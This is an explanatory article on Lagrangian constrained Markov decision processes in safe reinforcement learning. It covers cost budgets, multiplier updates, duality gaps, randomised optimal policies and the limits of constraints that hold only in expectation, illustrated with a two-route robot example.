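# Lagrangian constrained Markov decision processes, and why a strong task reward can override a safety penalty

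## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and what does a Lagrange multiplier do?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions to earn reward and must keep the expected total of some cost within a limit. Engineers use CMDPs for problems such as running a communication network, where delivering data faster uses more power. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, researchers use them to state safety requirements. The reward measures how well the agent does its task, and the cost counts something the designer wants to limit, such as collisions.

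The usual way to train an agent under such a budget is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every unit of cost, and to raise or lower the weight of that penalty during training until the agent's cost comes down to the budget. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. Because the penalty and the task reward enter the same sum, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, so that the agent does its task well but exceeds the budget.

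### States, actions, reward and cost

A constrained Markov decision process builds on an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines by five things: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

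The agent's aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

J_R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The E stands for an average over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choice of actions and the environment's responses. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about a third of the weight of an immediate one.

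A CMDP adds a cost function c(s, a) and a budget d. The expected total cost J_C(π) has the same formula as J_R(π), with c in the place of r. The problem is then:

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Policies that meet the condition are called feasible. A designer can add more costs, each with its own budget and multiplier, but one cost is enough to show how the method works.

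A discounted safety budget limits late accidents less strictly than early ones. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a collision at the start. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) avoids this by summing undiscounted costs over episodes of finite length. The cost is 1 on any time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so J_C is the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

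### Where the model came from, and why designers like a budget

Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and one chapter covers controlling the flow into a single-server queue. Wireless transmission is a simple example. As Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) explain, a sender that wants to minimise delay should always transmit at full power, since that makes success more likely. The problem becomes interesting only when average and peak power are limited, and these limits make it a CMDP.

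Ray and his co-authors, then at OpenAI, proposed CMDPs as the common formalism for safe exploration, which means letting an agent learn by trial and error without causing serious harm. Kushwaha and colleagues say CMDPs have been the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning in recent years. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a different algorithm for hard constraints, still includes two multiplier methods among its baselines.

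Instead of a budget, the designer could set a fixed penalty, a weight on the cost that does not change during training. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable even after the fines. With a budget, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

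Ray and colleagues point out that a designer cannot convert a safety specification into the right weight and check it before running the learning algorithm. A weight that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing. Somebody also has to choose a budget, but its units, such as collisions per episode, have meaning outside the training run, so a regulator or customer can have a view on it.

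They give two further reasons for keeping reward and cost separate. First, safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. The budget marks that point, which a plain weighted sum has no way to do. Second, a cost function can carry over between tasks. A rule against striking people applies to a robot whatever it is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next.

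Critics reply that this only moves the difficulty. Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one gives an unsafe agent that is comfortably within budget. Ray and his co-authors answer that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements by the same techniques that they use to learn rewards. I̶n̶

 practice, then, a budget removes the guesswork about the weight and leaves the guesswork about what c should measure.

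### The Lagrangian

To get from a budget to a penalty, write both into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget. Suppose an opponent sets λ to minimise L after seeing the policy. If the policy exceeds its budget, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by choosing a large enough λ. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L equals the plain reward J_R. A policy that maximises L against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

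Training algorithms work in the other order. They take λ as given, look for the best policy at that λ, and then move λ. (Whether the change of order leaves the answer the same is a matter for duality theory.) The advantage of this order is practical. Once λ is fixed, the term λd is a constant that no policy can affect, and what remains is an ordinary MDP with a new reward:

r(s, a) − λ c(s, a)

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on that. The budget drops out of the policy's problem and matters only for setting λ.

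In this form, λ is the amount of reward the agent loses for each unit of cost it incurs. When λ = 0, cost has no effect on the agent's choices, and when λ = 3, an action that adds one unit of cost is worth taking only if it also adds more than 3 units of reward.

### A robot with two routes

In a minimal example, a robot chooses between a fast and a slow route once per episode, so discounting has no effect. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 1, and the slow route earns 4 and has no cost. The cost budget is 0.1.

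Let p be the probability that the robot takes the fast route. Its expected reward is 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p, and its expected cost is p. The expected reward rises with p, and the budget caps p at 0.1, so the best feasible policy takes the fast route one time in ten and has an expected reward of 4.6.

The Lagrangian for this problem is

L(p, λ) = 4 + 6p − λ(p − 0.1) = 4 + 0.1λ + (6 − λ)p

The best choice of p depends on the sign of 6 − λ. When λ is below 6, L increases with p, so the best choice is p = 1. When λ is above 6, L decreases with p, so the best choice is p = 0.

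| λ | Fast route, r − λc | Slow route, r − λc | Best p | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 5.9 | 4.1 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | any | 4 to 10 | 0 to 1 |
| 6.1 | 3.9 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A penalty of 5.9 is more than half of the fast route's reward, but it does not change the best policy. The robot still takes the fast route every time, and its cost is ten times the budget.

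The critical value, 6, is the optimal multiplier λ*. It is also the rate at which the best feasible reward rises as the budget d increases, which economists call a shadow price. Raising d from 0.1 to 0.2 increases that reward from 4.6 to 5.2, or 6 units of reward per unit of budget. If the budget were above 1, the robot could take the fast route every time without exceeding it, so extra budget would not increase the reward and λ* would be zero.

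Knowing λ* is not enough to find the right policy. At λ = 6 the two routes tie, and every p from 0 to 1 gives L = 4.6. An algorithm for ordinary MDPs can settle the tie by always taking one route, but p = 1 exceeds the budget and p = 0 gives up 0.6 of reward that the budget allows. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but in a CMDP every optimal policy may have to randomise. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post on how CMDPs differ from MDPs, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right weights turn a CMDP into an MDP.

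A finite CMDP with n constraints has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states, by a result in Altman's book. According to the post, though, randomisation can be hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where somebody may have to account for a particular decision. An operator may not want a robot that randomly takes a risk on one run in ten, even if its policy is optimal in the model.

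### Primal-dual training

In a problem this small one can read λ* off the formula. For a finite CMDP with known transition probabilities and a moderate number of states, linear programming gives the answer. A robot with a camera and a neural network for a policy offers neither option, so the training procedure has to find the policy and the price together, from experience. Optimisation theorists call the policy the primal variable and λ the dual variable, hence "primal-dual". One round goes like this:

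1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and the cost at every step.
2. Average the total cost per episode, which gives an estimate of J_C. For each action, estimate how much more reward and how much more cost it led to than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.
3. Change the policy so that actions with a high value of r − λc become more likely.
4. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.
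5. Start again with the new policy and the new λ.

Step 4 raises λ when the agent exceeds the safety limit and lowers it when the agent is below the limit. The max keeps λ from going negative, which would reward the agent for doing harm.

When the algorithm in step 3 is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the result is PPO-Lagrangian. PPO limits how far one batch of data can move the policy by removing the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set ratio. Poupart (2025) gives the full loop in *Lecture 10* of a university course, where λ starts at 1 and is updated as each episode comes in, before the policy. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the OmniSafe software library, describes updating the multiplier after the policy.

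The same documentation gives the Lagrangian as J_R − λJ_C, leaving out the budget d. This is harmless in step 3, where λd is a constant, but it would be a serious mistake in step 4, because without d the multiplier would keep rising as long as the agent incurred any cost. The library's formula for updating λ therefore includes d.

Suppose the two-route robot goes through the loop with η = 0.5, starting at λ = 0, and step 3 always finds the best policy for the current λ. The robot takes the fast route, whose cost of 1 exceeds the budget by 0.9, so each round adds 0.45 to λ. After 13 rounds λ is 5.85 and the robot still takes the fast route. The fourteenth round raises λ to 6.3, and the robot switches entirely to the slow route. Its cost is now 0.1 under budget, so λ falls by 0.05 a round until the fast route is the best policy again, and λ keeps oscillating around 6. A neural network policy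 changes more gradually, though it can oscillate too.

So the robot broke its budget for 14 rounds before the penalty had any effect. With η = 0.05, it would have done so for 134 rounds. Ray and colleagues argue that constraints address the need for safety during training as well as after it, but they acknowledge that the CMDP framework doesn't itself provide a way to achieve this. A multiplier that starts low rises only after the agent exceeds its budget. But according to OmniSafe, a large initial λ or a large step size can leave the agent with little reward.

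The loop brings costs down on harder problems. Ray and his co-authors trained simulated robots in 18 cluttered environments to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching hazards. They compared PPO-Lagrangian with plain PPO, which received no information about the cost. Averaged over the environments, PPO-Lagrangian ended training with 2.6% of plain PPO's excess over the cost budget and 24% of its task reward. A designer under pressure to improve task performance would therefore be tempted to loosen the budget or lower λ.

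### What has to go right

With two routes and one decision, the Lagrangian and the constrained problem agree at some value of the multiplier, and the training loop can get close to that value. In larger problems, four things can go wrong, and they have different remedies.

Such a λ may not exist. In the opponent argument above, λ is chosen after the policy, but in training it is chosen first, and the two orders give the same answer only under certain conditions.

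The average may obscure important differences in cost between runs or between places. The policy with p = 0.1 satisfies its budget, but the robot still incurs the full cost of 1 on one run in ten. If the robot worked in ten equally busy buildings, it could always take the fast route in one and never in the others, and J_C would be the same.

The penalty may be too low. If a designer fixes it at 5, the robot always takes the fast route. If a new contract raises the reward for that route from 10 to 100, the penalty needed to hold the robot back rises from 6 to 96, and a penalty that used to work no longer changes the robot's choice. A learned multiplier can rise to the new level, but this takes time.

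Even a large enough λ may not have its full effect on the policy update. Training code often rescales rewards and costs before using them in step 3. If this shrinks the cost term relative to the reward term, the robot can keep taking the fast route even when the logged λ is well above 6.

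## When does the Lagrangian problem have the same answer as the constrained one?

In training, λ is set before the policy is chosen, whereas in the constrained problem the opponent chooses λ after seeing the policy. For CMDPs, the best value is the same in either order under fairly mild conditions. The reason is easiest to see if we describe a policy by how often it leads the agent to each state and action.

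### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure ρ of a policy gives the share of the agent's discounted time that it spends in state s taking action a:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1. Expected return is then a weighted sum of these entries:

J_R(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a)

The cost J_C has the same formula, with c in place of r. Both are linear in ρ, so an occupancy measure halfway between two others has a reward and a cost halfway between theirs.

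Expected reward and cost are not linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose a robot enters a corridor with probability p and, once inside, picks up a parcel with probability q. The parcel is worth 1, so the expected reward without discounting is pq. The policy p = q = 1 earns 1 and the policy p = q = 0 earns 0. Averaging their probabilities gives p = q = 0.5, which earns only 0.25. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives the policy p = 0.5, q = 1, under which the robot enters the corridor in half of the episodes and always picks up the parcel there, earning 0.5.

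Dividing an occupancy measure ρ(s, a) by its total for state s gives the probability of action a in that state, which turns the measure back into a policy. Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses this to prove that an agent needs no memory to solve a CMDP. For any policy that depends on the full history, there is a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and cost.

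A table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure if it satisfies one equation for each state s:

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The left side counts visits to s and the right side counts arrivals there. These equations are linear too, so a finite CMDP can be solved as a linear programme, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. For the two-route robot, ρ(fast) is p and ρ(slow) is 1 − p. The programme maximises 10ρ(fast) + 4ρ(slow) subject to ρ(fast) + ρ(slow) = 1 and ρ(fast) ≤ 0.1.

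### The dual function

Let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy reaches at a given λ. This is the dual function, and for the two-route robot it is

g(λ) = max over p of [ 4 + 0.1λ + (6 − λ)p ] = 4 + 0.1λ + max(0, 6 − λ)

When λ is below 6, g(λ) equals 10 − 0.9λ, which falls as λ rises. Above 6, it equals 4 + 0.1λ, which rises with λ. The minimum is at λ = 6, where g is 4.6, the same as the expected reward of the best feasible policy.

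The dual function is never below that reward. A feasible policy has J_C − d ≤ 0, so subtracting λ(J_C − d) leaves its reward unchanged or increases it. The best feasible policy therefore has a Lagrangian of at least 4.6 at every λ, and g is at least as large because it is the maximum over all policies. This means every λ gives an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy, such as 7.3 at λ = 3 or 5.2 at λ = 12. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest upper bound. The duality gap is the difference between that lowest bound and the constrained optimum, and it is zero in this example.

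The slope of g is d − J_C, where J_C is the cost of the best policy at that λ. The slope is −0.9 when the robot always takes the fast route and +0.1 when it always takes the slow one. Step 4 of the training loop moves λ downhill on g. Because g is a maximum of straight lines, it is convex, so λ can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global, however complicated the policies are.

If the operator bans randomisation, p must be 0 or 1, and the best feasible reward drops to 4. But g stays the same, because one of the two pure routes always attains the maximum over p. The minimum of g is still 4.6, so the gap is at least 0.6 for every multiplier.

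### The theorem and its conditions

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for discounted CMDPs, including those with continuous states and actions. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded, that the agent may use any randomised policy, and that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin (Slater's condition).

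The proof first shows that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for budgets d₁ and d₂, some policy has the averaged occupancy. Its cost is at most the average of the two budgets, and its reward is the average of the two rewards. So the best reward at the middle budget is at least the average of the best rewards at d₁ and d₂. A standard result in optimisation then gives a zero gap between the optimal values of the Lagrangian and constrained problems.

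For the two-route robot, the curve is 4 + 6d up to d = 1 and flat after that, which is concave. Without randomisation, the curve is a step function, equal to 4 for budgets below 1 and 10 for budgets of 1 or more. This function is not concave, which is why there was a gap of 0.6.

The robot meets Slater's condition because the slow route has a cost of 0, which is below the budget of 0.1. With a budget of 0, the condition would fail because no policy could have a cost below the budget. The gap would still be zero, as it is for any feasible finite linear programme with a finite optimum, but every λ from 6 upwards would minimise g, and step 4 would never lower λ, for the same reason that the condition fails. Slater's condition prevents this and gives an upper bound on λ*. A budget of 0 is the obvious way to write "never hit a person", so designers may well run into this case.

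The theorem also assumes a single fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range, and the agent must do well in the worst case. The duality gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a point. In such problems a policy has no single occupancy measure, because the transition probabilities that are worst for its reward may differ from those that are worst for its cost.

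### Neural network policies

A neural network cannot represent every policy. Suppose, though, that for any policy there is a setting of the network's weights whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in each state. For this case Paternain and colleagues prove a second theorem. With one cost, the best value D that multipliers can find satisfies

J* − (B_r + λ_ε B_c) ε/(1 − γ) ≤ D ≤ J*

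J* is the constrained optimum over all policies, and B_r and B_c are the largest magnitudes of the reward and cost in a single step. λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a budget tightened by B_c ε/(1 − γ).

If the two-route robot chooses a route at every step forever, with γ = 0.99 and a total discounted budget of 10, the best total reward is 460. A network with ε = 0.001 loses at most 1.6 of that, while one with ε = 0.05 could lose 80. The error grows with the horizon because small mistakes in the policy add up over more steps. The bound is on the dual value, so even a small error does not guarantee that the policy at the end of training is within its budget.

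In a grid experiment, an agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges. The shorter path used an unsafe bridge, which the constraint required the agent to avoid with 99% probability. The gap almost vanished when an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each λ. It shrank more slowly with a single policy-gradient step per round, and in that case the theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero. When the policy had to behave the same way across each block of neighbouring squares, the gap grew with the size of the blocks, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

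That experiment used a table of probabilities. According to the paper, the networks in use are often not flexible enough for the theorem to apply, because they usually output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A bell curve over steering angles, for example, cannot put nine tenths of its probability near one angle and one tenth near another without also covering the angles in between. If the best feasible policy is a mixture of two distinct manoeuvres, such a network may be far from it.

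### Why λ* does not give the policy

A zero gap means that the two problems have the same best value, but a solution to the Lagrangian problem may still not solve the constrained one. The two routes tie at λ = 6, for example, but only p = 0.1 solves the constrained problem.

Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she plays. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. She can avoid being exploited only by playing each move a third of the time too. The robot's policy corresponds to Alice's strategy, and the multiplier λ corresponds to Bob's. If the robot always takes the slow route, the Lagrangian is 4.6 at λ = 6 but drops to 4 when λ falls to 0. If it always takes the fast route, the Lagrangian falls without limit as λ rises. At p = 0.1, the Lagrangian is 4.6 for every λ.

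So when λ* is positive, an optimal policy has to maximise the Lagrangian at λ*, and its cost has to equal the budget exactly. A linear programme handles both conditions together and returns p = 0.1 directly. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that receives only the reward r − 6c has no information about the second condition.

The answer may be a mixture because of the geometry of occupancy measures. The occupancy measures of a finite MDP form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function on such a solid reaches its maximum at a corner, so an ordinary MDP never needs randomisation. A budget cuts through the solid and creates new corners, which can be mixtures of deterministic policies. In the two-route problem, the solid is the line from p = 0 to p = 1, and the budget cuts it at p = 0.1.

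With n budgets, a solution at a corner of the linear programme randomises in at most n states. Such a solution has at most as many positive entries as there are equations and budgets combined. There is one equation for each state, and every state the agent visits needs at least one positive entry, for an action taken there. That leaves at most n positive entries for second actions.

So in a large problem with one budget, the two deterministic policies on either side of the optimum typically differ in a single state. Choosing the wrong policy may do little harm if the agent rarely visits that state. The two-route robot is the worst case because it makes only one decision, and the optimum requires randomizing it.

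The constrained problem is harder to solve if the policy must be deterministic. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a result of Eugene Feinberg (2000) that even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on all large problems. The proof turns a map of one-way streets into an MDP where the agent earns 1 each time it leaves a chosen junction. Two constraints require its expected return to equal what it would earn by coming back to that junction every N steps, where N is the number of junctions. A deterministic policy can meet them only by visiting every junction once before it returns, and finding such a tour is a classic hard problem.

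### Can a single reward express a constraint?

The reward hypothesis, from the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Szepesvári argues that CMDPs count against it, because some CMDPs have no deterministic optimal policy, while a single reward on the same states and actions always has one.

He adds that in an ordinary MDP one policy can be optimal from every starting state, whereas in a CMDP the best policy can depend on how often episodes start in each state. In his two-state example, starting on the right creates slack in the constraint, and a rewarding move on the left uses it up. The agent can make that move every time if half of the episodes start on the left, but only one time in three if three quarters do.

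Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, extend the argument to any goal of minimising a convex function of the occupancy measure, which includes CMDPs and exploring all states and actions as evenly as possible. Assuming finitely many states and actions, they prove that for some of these goals no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. The title still holds because a reward that changes during training is enough. One algorithm sets the reward, another learns a policy for it, and the average of the resulting occupancy measures approaches the solution if both algorithms do well enough over time.

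A stricter test is whether a single reward can rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use this test because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to compare imperfect ones. They prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Their constrained objective ranks every policy that meets the constraint above every policy that doesn't. It ranks the first group by task reward and the second by how close they come to meeting the constraint. No single reward gives this ranking, except when every policy meets the constraint, when no policy can exceed the required level, or when the task reward and the constraint's reward rank policies identically.

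On this ranking, the two-route robot does better as p rises to 0.1, but at p = 0.11 it is worse than at p = 0. But any single reward for the two routes gives an expected value that is a straight line in p, so it cannot peak at 0.1.

It is debatable whether this is a fault in the reward hypothesis or in constrained goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves that the hypothesis holds exactly when preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth is about how preferences change when an outcome is delayed. Constrained objectives break one of the standard axioms, independence, under which someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A when a coin toss might replace either with the same third option.

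The two-route robot also illustrates this. Plan A always takes the slow route, and plan B takes the fast route one time in five. A is preferable because B exceeds the budget. Now the robot tosses a coin before each trip, follows its plan on heads, and takes the slow route on tails. A still earns 4. B takes the fast route one time in ten overall, which is within budget and earns 4.6, so B is now preferable.

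Bowling and colleagues claim that constrained objectives also break continuity, the axiom that some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as one in between. The claim is correct, although their example treats as infeasible an outcome that their own table makes feasible. Going fast one time in ten is better than always going slow, which is better than always going fast. Mixing any amount of always going fast into the first plan exceeds the budget, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as always going slow.

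A defender of the reward hypothesis could say that nobody should have such preferences, because a collision does the same damage whatever happens on other trips. If so, the goal should be stated as a fixed penalty per collision. But a regulator's limit on collisions per thousand trips applies to an average, and an engineer who must comply with it has a constrained problem whether or not the limit satisfies the axioms.

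### Adding the multiplier to the state

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, accept that no fixed weights will work and instead change what the agent can observe. Their example is a monitoring task with three regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of regions 1 and 2, and otherwise as much time as possible in region 0. From region 0 it must move to region 1 or 2, where it can stay or return to region 0.

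An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step solves the task, spending a third of its time in each region. The constraints set minimum requirements for time in regions 1 and 2, so their multipliers act as bonuses for time spent there. If both bonuses are below 1, the best policy spends half of its time in region 0, which is the most the rules allow. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy stays forever in the region with the larger bonus. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same. The optimal multipliers are therefore both 1, and they give no information about which policy to choose.

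This solution has two stages. During training, the agent learns a policy that takes both the state and λ as inputs, and it trains on many values of λ. After deployment, the policy stays fixed but λ keeps changing. The system measures how far the agent is above or below each requirement over a short period, then updates λ as in primal-dual training. The policy receives the new λ, which serves as a running record of how far behind the agent is.

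Under this scheme, the two-route robot chooses each route by a deterministic rule instead of at random. With the same step size as in the training example, λ climbs to around 6. After that, one fast trip pushes it above 6 and nine slow trips bring it back, so the robot takes the fast route exactly one time in ten and earns 4.6 on average. This partly answers the worry about accountability, because an operator can point to the value of λ that led to a particular fast trip.

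Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the long-run average along the agent's actual path meets every requirement. The agent's expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest amount by which any single step can miss or exceed a requirement. For the robot, with η = 0.5 and B = 0.9, this guarantees an average of about 4.4. They assume that rewards are bounded, that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, that measurements over each period are correct on average, and that the agent has learned the best policy for each λ. A variation of the theorem drops the assumption about measurements if the periods are long enough.

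The guarantee applies to the agent's path while λ is still changing, so any single policy along the way may be bad. If an engineer stops the updates when λ is 5.95 and ships that policy, the robot takes the fast route on every trip. The paper notes that ordinary primal-dual training has the same weakness, since the policy at the last iteration may be far from optimal. Averaging the policies from many iterations would also work in theory, but it is hard to do with neural networks. The paper's method needs a reliable measurement of cost for as long as the system runs, which may be available in a laboratory but not in a product.

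In a larger test, an agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The agent had no other task reward to maximise, so the test does not measure how much reward the method gives up.

In a recent variant, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a running account of the constraint itself to the state and adjusts the reward whenever the account changes. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues (2022) set the reward to minus infinity once the account was overdrawn. The new adjustment stays bounded, and the paper uses this to prove limits on both the reward lost and the constraint violation. In both methods the agent again maximises a single reward, but this reward depends on the account as well as the original state and action.

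## What does it mean that a constraint holds only in expectation?

A policy can solve a constrained problem exactly and still exceed the budget in many episodes. The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d limits the total cost averaged over starting states, time and chance events during an episode. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this explicitly in its definition of safety, which limits expected cost but does not guarantee that every run stays within d.

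### Averaging over chance

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost budget of 25 that has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. The mean cost is 10, well within the budget, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget.

Two policies with the same mean cost can also lead to very different accidents. The two-route robot meets its budget of 0.1 by taking the fast route, which has a cost of 1, on one trip in ten. If we add a third route across a railway line, with a cost of 100, the robot can also have a mean cost of 0.1 by crossing the line on one trip in a thousand and otherwise taking the slow route. The update to λ depends only on J_C − d, so it is the same for the first policy's frequent small violations and the second's rare severe ones.

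The optimal policy under the constraint may even be the one that leads to the severe accidents. If the railway route earns a reward of 704, crossing once in a thousand trips gives an expected reward of 4.7, compared with 4.6 for the best use of the fast route. The choice depends only on how much reward each route adds per unit of cost, which is 7 for the railway and 6 for the fast route.

If being hit by a train is a thousand times worse than a scrape, the designer should set its cost to 1,000 instead of 100, and then the robot would stay off the line. Changing the cost works when single events differ in severity, but it doesn't help when the harm depends on how costs accumulate. A cost that adds up over steps and episodes gives the same total for ten injuries to one person as for one injury to each of ten people, although the first may be worse.

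Rare costs are also hard to measure. In 100 test runs of the railway policy, the chance of seeing no accident is 90%, and the measured cost is then 0. If one accident occurs, the measured cost is 1, ten times the budget. Primal-dual training would lower λ after most batches and raise it sharply after a few.

Some methods guarantee with high probability that the mean cost is within budget, but individual episodes can still exceed it. Even if we are 95% sure that the mean cost is below 25, one episode in ten could cost 100. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves this kind of guarantee about the mean for every policy that its algorithm runs while learning. Safe RLHF, which trains a language model to be helpful while limiting its mean score for harm, lacks even this guarantee, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025).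 That paper proposes a way to add it.

### Averaging over time

Under an undiscounted episode budget, an episode's total cost doesn't depend on when the costs occur. If each unsafe step costs 1, a robot that brushes against 25 people for one step each has the same cost as a robot that pins one person to a wall for 25 steps.

For agents that run indefinitely, the choice of average matters a great deal. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) defines two constraints, one on the discounted total and one on the long-run cost per step:

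lim (1/N) E[ c(s₀, a₀) + … + c(s_{N−1}, a_{N−1}) ] as N → ∞

Suppose a robot does one unit of damage on each of its first 1,000 steps and none afterward. Its long-run average damage per step is 0, because the total stays at 1,000 while the number of steps grows without limit. A discounted total would count this early damage, but it gives almost no weight to damage that comes late.

Costs can also cancel out during training. Studies of learning in CMDPs often add up the violations of successive policies, where a violation is expected cost minus budget. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) distinguishes a soft total, in which negative violations offset positive ones, from a hard total that counts only positive ones. In the earlier training example, the robot exceeded its budget by 0.9 in each of the first 14 rounds and then in about one round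 in ten. After 1,000 further rounds, the soft total is still about 12, while the hard total has passed 100. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) describes the hard measure as much stricter and especially important for safety-critical applications.

### Averaging over starting states and prompts

A medical chatbot might have 1,000 users a day. Ten of them ask whether they can combine two certain medicines, and the chatbot gives each of them a dangerous answer. The other 990 ask routine questions and get good answers. With a cost of 1 for a dangerous answer, the mean cost is 0.01, which is within a budget of 0.02, even though everyone who asks about those medicines gets a dangerous answer.

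The same people bear all of the risk, whereas bad luck would expose all users equally. The mean also depends on who else uses the product. If 1,000 more people sign up and ask routine questions, the mean falls to 0.005, but the ten are no better off. If the share of questions about those medicines rises to 5%, the same chatbot exceeds its budget.

Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, point out that a limit on a self-driving car's expected cost leaves room for dangerous behaviour in situations the car rarely meets. If a child runs into the road on one drive in 10,000 and the car never brakes, the average rises by only 0.0001 collisions per drive.

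Tetteh and Fleming measured how far the worst episodes were from the mean. They ran trained policies for 100 episodes each on simulated robot tasks with a cost budget of 25, then averaged the ten episodes with the highest cost. In one navigation task, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which also constrains expected cost, had a mean cost of 19 but a worst-tenth average of 139. In a task where the robot pushes a box, a Lagrangian method had a mean of 8 and a worst-tenth average of 76. The policies acted deterministically and every episode had a new layout, so much of the spread probably came from the layouts.

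These policies also performed poorly at their tasks. CPO's reward was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the high-scoring algorithms, whose mean costs were over budget. The box-pushing robot received almost no reward. Tetteh and Fleming found policies with safe worst episodes only in running tasks, where safe and successful episodes were common. In one of these tasks, the same Lagrangian method trained a four-legged robot to run below a speed limit. It achieved a high reward with a mean cost of 2.9, and the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 6.1.

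### Why negative costs are worse than violation counts

When costs cannot be negative, a budget d on the mean cost also limits how common bad episodes are. If a share q of episodes cost at least k, they add at least qk to the mean. The other episodes cannot offset this, so q is at most d/k. With a budget of 25, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more. If the cost counts unsafe steps and the budget is 0.1, at most one episode in ten can contain an unsafe step.

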